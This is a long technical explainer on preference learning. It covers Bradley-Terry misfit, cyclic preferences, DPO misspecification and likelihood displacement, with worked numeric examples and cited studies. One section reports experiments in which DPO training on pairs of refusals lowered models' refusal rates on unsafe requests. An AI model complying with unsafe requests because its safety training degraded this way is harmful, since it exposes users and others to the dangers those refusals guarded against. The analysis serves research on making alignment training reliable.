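Reward models and DPO both predict choices from the difference between two scores, and some preferences don't fit this form. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. A model that predicted 70% for each pair would have a log loss of 0.611, the entropy of a 70/30 split. But to make those predictions from score differences, it would have to score A 0.847 higher than B, B 0.847 higher than C, and C 0.847 higher than A, which is impossible.

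If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. A small increase in A's score improves the prediction for A against B and worsens the one for C against A by the same amount, so the gradient is zero. Log loss is convex in the scores, so this is the minimum. The model predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.693, no better than before training.

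Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 are more accurate than equal scores, although their loss is slightly higher, at 0.696. They predict 57% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for equal scores if a tie counts as half right. Log loss is a consistent surrogate for accuracy when the model can set each margin separately, which scores do not allow.

The best fit also depends on which pairs people compared. If the data contain hardly any comparisons of C with A, the best scores put A above B and B above C by 0.847 each. The model then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although people prefer C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a projection, which finds the preferences with the smallest KL divergence from the data among all those that scores can represent. When the fit is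 imperfect, changing the mix of pairs can change which preferences are closest.

### A consistent order can fail to fit too

Suppose that people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Each preference has odds of 4 to 1, and the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so under the model A must beat C 94% of the time, however people actually compare A and C. If everybody agrees that A is best and C is worst, but one label in five is wrong, the labels will favour A over C only 80% of the time.

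With equal numbers of each pair, the best scores predict 73% for the two neighbouring pairs and 87% for A against C. The loss is 0.518, compared with an attainable 0.500. The scores put all three pairs in the right order, so only the predicted probabilities are wrong. A choice model that allows for random errors, like the one Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, can fit this case with the right error rate. It cannot fit the circle, because any model in which the higher score wins more often rules out cycles.

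### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from fitting any scores. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. For three answers to the same prompt, the curl is the sum around the triangle:

$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1).$$

If $f$ is a difference of scores, every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero. The sum is 3 × 0.847 = 2.54 in the circle and 1.386 + 1.386 − 1.386 = 1.386 in the 80% example. The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average of the squared curl over random prompts and triples of answers. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

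The curl bounds the excess loss of the best scores, meaning their loss above the attainable minimum. The scores that fit the log odds best by least squares spread the curl evenly over the triangle, so each of the three log odds is wrong by a third of it. The curvature of log loss is at most 1/4, so an error of $e$ in the log odds adds at most $e^2/8$ to the loss. For three equally common pairs, the excess loss is therefore at most $\text{curl}^2/72$. Wills and colleagues draw answers independently, so the same answer can come up twice, and in their notation the bound is $\mathcal I/24$.

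They also prove a lower bound of $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$, provided that all the true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Converted in the same way, the bounds for the two examples are:

| | Circle at 70% | Consistent order at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Curl | 2.54 | 1.39 |
| Lower bound on excess loss | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Actual excess loss of the best scores | 0.082 | 0.017 |
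| Upper bound | 0.090 | 0.027 |

In the circle example, the upper bound is close to the actual value. The lower bound becomes very weak when people nearly agree on some pairs. With $\delta=0.01$, it is 2,500 times smaller than the upper bound. The lower bound still matters in principle because it is positive and applies to networks of any size.

Two other sources of error do respond to more resources. For a network whose scores are limited to a fixed range, and which reaches the lowest training loss on $n$ pairs, Wills and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\alpha$

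$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;\underbrace{C\,(LN)^{-4a/d}}_{\text{limited capacity}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I}_{\text{misfit}}+\underbrace{8\,\mathfrak R_n+2M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{limited data}}.$$

$L$ and $N$ are the network's depth and width, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $a$, at most 1, describes how smoothly the ideal score varies. $M$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the network could fit random labels. A larger network reduces the capacity term but can increase $\mathfrak R_n$. More data usually reduce the last two terms, but neither more data nor a larger network changes $\mathcal I$.

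This formula is more useful for classifying errors than for forecasting them. With 1,000 input dimensions and $a=1$, multiplying the product of depth and width by a million shrinks the capacity term by only 5%. With 100,000 pairs, scores between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is 0.018, about as large as the whole misfit in the 80% example. The theory also requires every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes pairs whose labels depend only on which model wrote each answer.

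### How much accuracy an excess loss can cost

Let $\mathcal L$ be a model's expected log loss and $P$ its accuracy in predicting choices, with $\mathcal L^*$ and $P^*$ the best values that any predictor could reach, including one that doesn't use scores. Wills and colleagues apply a standard result, the calibration inequality:

$$P^*-P\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)}.$$

If the excess loss is 0.02, the lost accuracy is at most $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, or 20 percentage points. This bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. The excess loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, so the two probabilities differ by at most the square root of half the excess loss. The lost accuracy on the pair is at most twice that difference.

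A model can come close to the worst case. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every pair and the model gives the more popular answer a probability just below one half. Its excess loss is 0.020, and its accuracy is 40% instead of 60%. In the consistent 80% example, by contrast, an excess loss of 0.017 does not reduce accuracy. To guarantee that accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point, the excess loss would have to be at most 0.00005.

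For DPO, Wills and colleagues call this accuracy "contextual preference accuracy". It is the share of choices for which the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. An unchanged ratio counts as half. As with the DPO loss, a pair can count as correct even if the policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer. The measure also depends only on pairs of existing answers, so it can be perfect while the policy's new answers are poor.

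### When the policy cannot express the right scores

A policy that is too limited can fail to fit even preferences with zero curl. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so a separate reward model could fit their preferences exactly. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely, and no value of $\theta$ makes both A and B more likely than C.

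DPO's result then depends on which pairs are in the data. With $\beta=1$ and unlimited choices, the loss is lowest at these policies:

| Pairs in the data | $\theta$ | Probability of A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Nearly all A against C | 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
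| Nearly all A against B | −0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |

In the second row, fitting the choices between A and C requires raising A's probability, and this policy can do that only by lowering the probability of B, the best answer. The expected reward therefore falls below its starting value. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model could not lower the expected reward this way if it reached its optimum, because the starting policy is always available with a KL penalty of zero.

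Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each training answer's score. A penalty steers these numbers towards combinations that would not change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, at least close to the reference model. The extra numbers can fit preferences that the policy can't express. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

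That is a large gain, but IPO reached 31.7% with the same network and the same form of score, so the restricted policy can't be the whole reason for DPO's poor result. Gopalan and colleagues also note that datasets usually have far fewer pairs than the network has parameters, so a large model may well be able to fit all its training pairs. The restriction would then mainly affect how the model generalises to other answers.

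### Adding up people who disagree

Group preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century. Reward models usually pool everyone's choices, so their training data can contain such a cycle.

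*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this circle to study what the network's internal features contribute to the excess loss. It splits that loss exactly into an embedding loss, which comes from answers that the features cannot distinguish, and an agreement cost, which comes from pooled preferences that no scores can fit. If the features distinguish all three answers, the excess of 0.057 is entirely agreement cost. If they cannot distinguish A from C, the excess is still 0.057, but all of it is embedding loss.

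In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers, richer features lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail and conclude that richer features can hurt. But richer features can't raise the total for the best possible fit, because scores based on them can always ignore the extra detail. A higher total must come from imperfect fitting or from a restriction on the scores.

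Pooling can also go wrong when the scores fit perfectly. Suppose that a fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the others get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. Each user chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model, with a score difference of five times the difference in benefit. The first group then chooses A 99% of the time, and the others choose B 62% of the time. Overall, each answer wins half the comparisons, so equal scores fit the data exactly. But A has an average benefit of 0.20 and B only 0.08. The overall win rates don't reflect this difference because the sigmoid flattens out, so a benefit ten times as large doesn't have ten times the effect on a choice.

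Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this problem for any mix of users. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the trained policy's average benefit. With the factor of five above and benefits between 0 and 1, no method that receives one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 when there are many possible answers. For a single reward model without a KL limit, they can guarantee only that distortion is at most 6.4.

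With a KL limit, the worst case for a single reward model grows exponentially with that factor. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve a popular answer C that the reference model hardly ever writes. A tiny minority loves B, and the majority finds A slightly useful. B wins a few more comparisons against C than A does, so it gets the higher score. The KL limit keeps the policy away from C, so the policy writes B, although A would benefit users far more on average. DPO has the same problem in this setting. The example relies on a large difference between the answers in the comparisons and those the reference model writes, and they leave open how bad the result can be without that difference.

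### How common cycles are

There is little evidence on real preference data. Wills and colleagues leave a method for estimating triangle-curl to future work, and the drop in agreement in Dong and colleagues' experiments combines the effects of cycles and of consistent orders that don't fit.

Counting cycles in the labels would be a misleading test of whether a single score can fit the preferences. If three answers are equally good and each pair has one label, a quarter of such triples form a cycle by chance, even though the Bradley–Terry model holds. But the InstructGPT labellers ranked all the answers to a prompt, so no labeller's record for that prompt could contain a cycle, even if their preferences did.

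Repeated choices on the same pairs avoid both problems but require a lot of data. In Bradley's taste test, for example, the 257 comparisons between products 1, 2 and 3 give a curl of about 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.5. For products 1, 2 and 4, the curl is about 0.5, with the same standard error. Both values are compatible with zero, and the products have a consistent order, but the estimates are too rough to rule out a moderate misfit.

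Dong and colleagues cite a theorem by Liu and others that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows. This can't hold for three answers in general. If people's rankings are random, with all six orders equally likely, the majority preferences of a very large group form a cycle only about 9% of the time. The theorem must therefore depend on the number of answers or on further assumptions. Even if there are many answers and at least one cycle exists, we can't tell from that alone how many training pairs it affects.

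### Models that score pairs directly

One way to represent cycles is to show the network both answers together and have it predict which one is preferred, without scoring each separately. But *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model's predictions can change when the two answers swap places, and that comparing all pairs of 16 answers takes 120 evaluations, whereas scoring each answer separately takes 16.

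Zhang and colleagues propose giving each answer a vector instead of a number. In the simplest case, the vector has two coordinates, $(a_i,b_i)$, and the log odds that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

$$a_i b_j-a_j b_i.$$

Swapping the answers changes only the sign of the log odds. If $b$ is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes $a_i-a_j$, the Bradley–Terry model. Three vectors of length about 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, give log odds of 0.847 for each step around the circle, so they fit the 70% example exactly. With enough coordinates, vectors can represent any pattern of preferences, and the network still processes each answer only once.

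The paper reports nearly perfect accuracy on a dataset of cyclic preferences, where a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing, and consistent gains on *RewardBench*. Zhang and colleagues built the cyclic dataset themselves, so the first result shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences, but not how often people have them. A model that allows every pattern of preferences also has less basis for predicting untested pairs. The Bradley–Terry model could predict the untested pair in Bradley's taste test because it allows so few patterns.

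### Answer distributions that nothing beats

A model of pairs does not determine which answer a policy should write, because in a cycle every answer loses to another. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In the 70% circle, the solution gives each answer a probability of one third. When the preferences are less symmetric, the solution can differ sharply from the one based on scores. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A the highest score, but a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. The Nash solution gives C a probability of two thirds and A and B one sixth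 each.

Gölz and colleagues show that, with or without a KL limit, this objective achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, which is about 2.5 in the example with the factor of five. The guarantee applies to the average across users, so some users may still get poor results. A policy that mixes answers may also give different replies to the same question, which is awkward when users want advice, though harmless when they want a poem.

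Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply Nash learning to models that generate images. They add a KL penalty for each player and use the duality gap to measure how far a policy is from the solution. Without the penalties, the gap is the highest win rate any policy can achieve against the current policy, minus the current policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. In the 70% circle, a policy that always writes A has a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the equal mix has a gap of zero.

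Hu and colleagues' training method compares outputs from the policy's previous version. Ideally, each output's score would be its average win rate against that version. Because each output gets a single score, no cycle can arise within one round, but the scores change as the policy does. In the circle, C has the highest win rate against a policy that always writes A, and B has the highest once the policy writes mostly C. Always switching to the output with the highest win rate would keep the policy moving around the circle forever, so they add a penalty for moving away from the previous version. Because estimating average win rates takes many comparisons, they train on observed choices instead, with the ordinary log loss on differences between log-ratios.

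## When the loss falls and the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. A policy can increase that difference by making the preferred answer more likely or the rejected one less likely. It can also make both less likely, as long as the rejected answer falls further. Take the first pair from the DPO example again, with $\beta=0.1$, and suppose that training ends like this:

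| | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −42 | −46 | −4 |
| Rejected answer | −44 | −54 | −10 |

The difference between the log-ratios is 6, so the margin is 0.6 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.437. This is lower than the loss of 0.554 in the earlier example, where the preferred answer became more likely, even though the preferred answer here is about 55 times less likely than before training.

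### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. People compared A with B and preferred A, but nobody judged C. Probabilities add up to 1, so if A and B both become less likely, C must become more likely.

| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (not judged) | Loss with $\beta=1$ | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0 |
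| First policy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.288 | 0.08 |
| Second policy | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.288 | 0.52 |

Both policies make A three times as likely as B, so their losses are equal for any $\beta$. The first policy produces A more often than the reference model did, while the second nearly always produces C. That may be fine if C is a good answer, but it is a serious failure if C is dangerous advice. The KL divergence distinguishes the two policies, but DPO does not compute it.

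### One prompt and one-word answers

By 2024 several groups had noticed that preferred answers often lose probability during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls while the loss also falls. Researchers had earlier attributed it to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, or the preceding SFT stage. *LeanPO* (2025), a paper on models for video, still lists these three explanations.

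Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt was a question about whether the model would make a certain statement. They trained each model for 100 steps to prefer one word to another, and repeated this with up to ten prompts. The same word counts as a different token if it has a space in front of it or starts with a lowercase letter.

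| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Largest average gain after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" after a space, +0.60 |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, +0.44 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes", +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No", +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" after a space, +0.69 |
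| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure", +0.86 |

The best-known result is that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, the gains were in versions of "no" instead, and in every row of the table the token with the largest final gain had the same meaning as the preferred one. The third column gives the largest fall between any two steps, and in four of the six rows the preferred token ended with a higher average probability than it had at the start.

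The experiment shows that displacement can occur with few examples and short answers, and it also occurred in models without the SFT stage. The experiment is weaker evidence that training ends with the opposite of what people preferred. The early steps still matter, because ordinary training uses each preference pair only once or a few times.

### How a third answer gains

This can happen with one-token answers because their logits share parameters. If training could change each logit separately, a step would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave that of "Yes" unchanged, so the probability of "No" could only rise. But the network computes an internal vector $h$ from the prompt and gives each token $k$ the logit $W_k\cdot h$, where $W_k$ is the token's own vector. To increase the margin, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$.

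Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how mild. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The direction of training is then (−1, 1), less negative and milder. Starting from $h=(1,1)$, one step of that size has this effect:

| | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
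| Never | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Yes | −1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

"No" and "Never" are both negative, so the difference between their token vectors points away from negative words. Real training also changes the token vectors, which by itself would make the preferred token more likely, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

In longer answers, once the preferred and rejected answers differ, their next tokens have different contexts, so the side effects of pushing one answer up and the other down no longer cancel. A reversed SFT step on the rejected answer lowers the logit of its token and raises all others in proportion to their probability. If three tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the third is rejected, a full step changes them to 0.88, 0.11 and 0.002. The most likely token gains probability, while the second token loses about 40% of its probability even though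 it was not rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it in a model with 410 million parameters trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

For whole answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the internal vectors. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over all positions of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

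$$H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

The theory behind the CHES score has a separate coefficient for every pair of token positions, but the score sets them all to 1. To test the score, researchers used it to sort the pairs of answers in UltraFeedback, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the range. Preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

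### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They took 435 such requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse them, and used 85% for training. Each model wrote two answers per request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model ranked them. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test requests.

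This resembles "No" and "Never". The pairs taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, and the lost probability went partly to compliance. Razin and colleagues then tried three changes:

| Training | Change in the preferred answers' log-probability, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus an SFT loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
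| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most |
| DPO on answers from other models, labelled by people | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering the data gave a higher refusal rate than adding an SFT loss, even though the preferred refusals still became much less likely. The models must have produced other refusals instead.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the unfiltered data. Five per cent of the training pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32, so a single pass over them would take one training step, compared with about twelve for the full set. Less training could explain why refusals didn't collapse, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. A run on a random 5% would show how much the selection itself contributed.

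### How often the preferred answer is the more likely one

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, examined absolute probabilities using ranking accuracy, which they defined as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They distinguish this from reward accuracy, which compares the two answers' log-ratios and is essentially what Wills and colleagues call contextual preference accuracy.

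Four widely used models, trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, had ranking accuracies between 40% and 42% on the AlpacaFarm dataset. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the accuracies to 53% or 54%. Much of the poor result therefore comes from length, because preferred answers tend to be longer and longer texts are less probable.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how low the loss must be before the ranking is correct. If the reference model's log-probability is $c$ higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

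$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a pair with $c=6$ needs a loss of 0.437 or less to be ranked correctly, and a pair with $c=20$ needs 0.127 or less. Displacement is a separate problem from wrong ranking. The pair at the start of this section has $c=-2$, so its ranking was correct from the beginning, and it stayed correct while the preferred answer lost probability.

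By the time the validation loss reached its minimum, DPO training of Pythia-2.8B on dialogue data had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening margins on pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) later described the same dependence on the reference model.

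Low ranking accuracy is less clearly bad. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

### Evidence from 2026

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) also found displacement when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

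They also explain why the loss permits this. The usual derivation of DPO starts from an objective that penalises departure from the reference model on every possible answer. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss. In the example with three answers, let $\beta=1$, let A and C have the same score, and let B's score be lower by $\log 3$. The two objectives then have these solutions:

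| Penalty covers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Only A and B | 0.110 | 0.037 | 0.853 |

Both solutions have the same DPO loss. With the narrower penalty, if some answer outside the data scores at least as high as those in it, every answer in the data ends with at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. The theorem shows that the DPO loss allows a large fall in these probabilities, but it does not predict which solution gradient descent will reach.

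The fall is not inevitable, although there is also an argument that it is. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. The same would be true of the preferred answers if they were a perfect sample of what the reference model writes, but they are a selected and finite sample. In the first policy of the earlier table, the average over all three answers is negative, yet A still gains. The low-CHES groups are also evidence that the fall is not inevitable.

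The win rates of Pipano and colleagues' models show when displacement went together with worse summaries. GPT-4 compared each model with the untrained one. SquaredPO is their proposed replacement for DPO:

| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one pass of DPO, many preferred summaries had become less likely, but the model's own summaries were no worse than before. After four passes, the model's summaries were much worse. Overfitting may explain part of this, since both problems grow as training continues.

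### Losses that penalise the fall

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer, multiplied by a coefficient. Its gradient always pushes that answer's probability up, although the push from the preference loss can still outweigh it. Others add a penalty that applies only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability. In the version by Arka Pal and colleagues (2024), the margin becomes

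$$m=\beta\left(\rho-\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the usual difference between the log-ratios and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne went further in *ORPO* (2024) and merged SFT and preference training into one stage without a reference model. Let $p$ be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it out, is

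$$\ell=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

The first term is the SFT loss per token, and the second is the log loss on a difference of log odds. Hong and colleagues chose odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected answer too strongly at this stage. If the preferred answer has $p_w=0.8$, a difference of 1 in log odds requires the rejected answer to have $p_l=0.60$, while a difference of 1 in log probabilities requires $p_l=0.29$.

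Applied to the pair at the start of this section, with 20 tokens in each answer, the losses change as follows:

| Loss | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.437 |
| DPO plus 0.1 × SFT loss | 4.893 | 5.037 |
| DPO with Pal and colleagues' penalty, $\lambda=5$ | 0.693 | 1.620 |
| ORPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.738 | 2.799 |

The change lowers only the DPO loss, but this result depends on the coefficients. The change would also lower the ORPO loss if $\lambda$ were above about 1.4. Razin and colleagues tried SFT coefficients between 0.01 and 1 for DPO but needed values between 10 and 1,000 for IPO, whose loss is on a larger scale.

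An SFT term also brings back the drawbacks of imitation, which matter most when the preferred answer is only better than a very weak one. A penalty that applies when the preferred answer's probability falls below its reference value avoids this pressure, but it doesn't control which answers gain the probability that the rejected answer loses. In the three-answer example, the policy (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) incurs no penalty and has the same DPO loss as the other two policies, even though C's probability has risen by half.

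SquaredPO needs no extra coefficient. It replaces the DPO score $\beta\log t$ with $\beta(\log t)/t$, where $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. When $\beta=0.1$ and the rejected answer's log-ratio is −3, its score is −6.0 instead of −0.3. If the preferred answer hasn't moved, the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is then about 0.002, so training stops pushing the two answers apart much earlier than it does with DPO. Only 4.21% of the preferred answers whose probability fell in the first pass kept falling in every later pass.

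The new score is highest at $t=e$, so once a preferred answer has become more than about 2.7 times as likely as before, any further gain lowers its score. SquaredPO's win rates were stable but never rose more than one point above 50%, so the method may have avoided damage partly by changing the model little. Pipano and colleagues used settings that suited DPO and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

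### Choosing pairs, or parts of answers

Filtering by CHES score leaves the loss function unchanged and requires only one pass over the data before training. However, it discards much of the data, at least 85% of the pairs in the refusal experiment. It removes pairs of similar answers, which may differ in exactly the detail a developer cares about, such as whether a refusal is polite. The scores also depend on the model, so the pairs must be selected again for each model. Without an adjustment for length, the filter tends to remove pairs with long rejected answers.

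*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps such pairs but uses them as comparison signals about an underlying objective, rather than minimising a margin loss on them.

*GAW-PO* (2026) works on individual tokens instead. A rejected answer usually contains many correct words, and DPO makes all of them less likely. GAW-PO gives less weight to tokens in the rejected answer that seem worth keeping. In its experiments, DPO did best at $\beta\approx0.02$ and lost almost all its performance at the smallest value tested, where GAW-PO had its best result. This fits the idea that making correct tokens less likely causes much of the damage, though the result does not establish the cause by itself.

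### When a falling probability does no harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. DPO has improved many models on general tasks, which they take as a sign that displacement is often benign in those tasks.

A fall in the probability of one exact text can reflect only a small change in the policy. If an answer has 100 tokens, a fall of 4 in its log-probability makes each token about 4% less likely on average. If a policy learns only to open with a different phrase, every preferred answer without that phrase becomes less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that answers similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained probability during DPO. The paper suggests that with a larger dataset, the same spillover between related pairs may cause displacement.

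Sometimes the original objective even requires the preferred answer to become less likely. Let A, B and C have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 3, with $\beta=1$ and the same reference model as before. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.11, 0.05 and 0.85. People preferred A to B, but C has a higher score than both, so A should lose probability. The comparison of A with B contains no information about C, so the DPO loss would be the same if C's score were −3.

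Displacement is most dangerous when the preferred and rejected answers share the property that matters, as two refusals do, and the likely alternatives lack it. Developers can check for this by sampling the trained model's answers to such prompts. The log-probability of the preferred answers is a poor substitute for sampling, since in the refusal experiment it fell both when the model refused much less often and when it refused more often.

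## The same loss on old and on newly generated answers

In the detector example, the network has no influence on which particles arrive. In preference training, however, the answers that matter afterwards are the model's own, and training changes them. As training proceeds, a fixed set of answer pairs resembles the model's output less and less, which breaks the assumption that training data and later use share one distribution.

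Suppose a developer asks the starting model about yellow leaves. The model digresses into gardening in 60% of its answers, mentions only chlorophyll in 38%, and in the other 2% also explains why the tree breaks the chlorophyll down. If the developer draws pairs of answers from this model, 84% of the pairs contain at least one digression. The model soon learns to stop digressing, and then gives the plain answer 95% of the time and the fuller one 5%. It still has to learn which of these two answers people prefer, but only 1.5% of the old pairs compare them, while 9.5% of pairs of newly generated answers do.

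### How often the generating model is refreshed

In offline DPO, someone collects all the answers and judgements before training starts. The answers may come from the starting model, from other models or from people, and the model trains on the pairs without generating new answers.

In each round of on-policy DPO, which many papers call online DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and a judge scores them. The trainer pairs a good answer with a bad one, usually the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and takes one step with the ordinary DPO loss. The updated model then answers the next batch. People can't judge answers at this speed, so the judge is nearly always a reward model or a program that checks results.

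Semi-online DPO lies between offline and on-policy training. A copy of the model writes the answers, and the trainer overwrites the copy with the current parameters every $s$ steps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats all three schedules as settings of $s$. Training is on-policy when $s=1$ and offline when the copy is never updated. A larger $s$ is more convenient because the copy can answer many batches of prompts in parallel.

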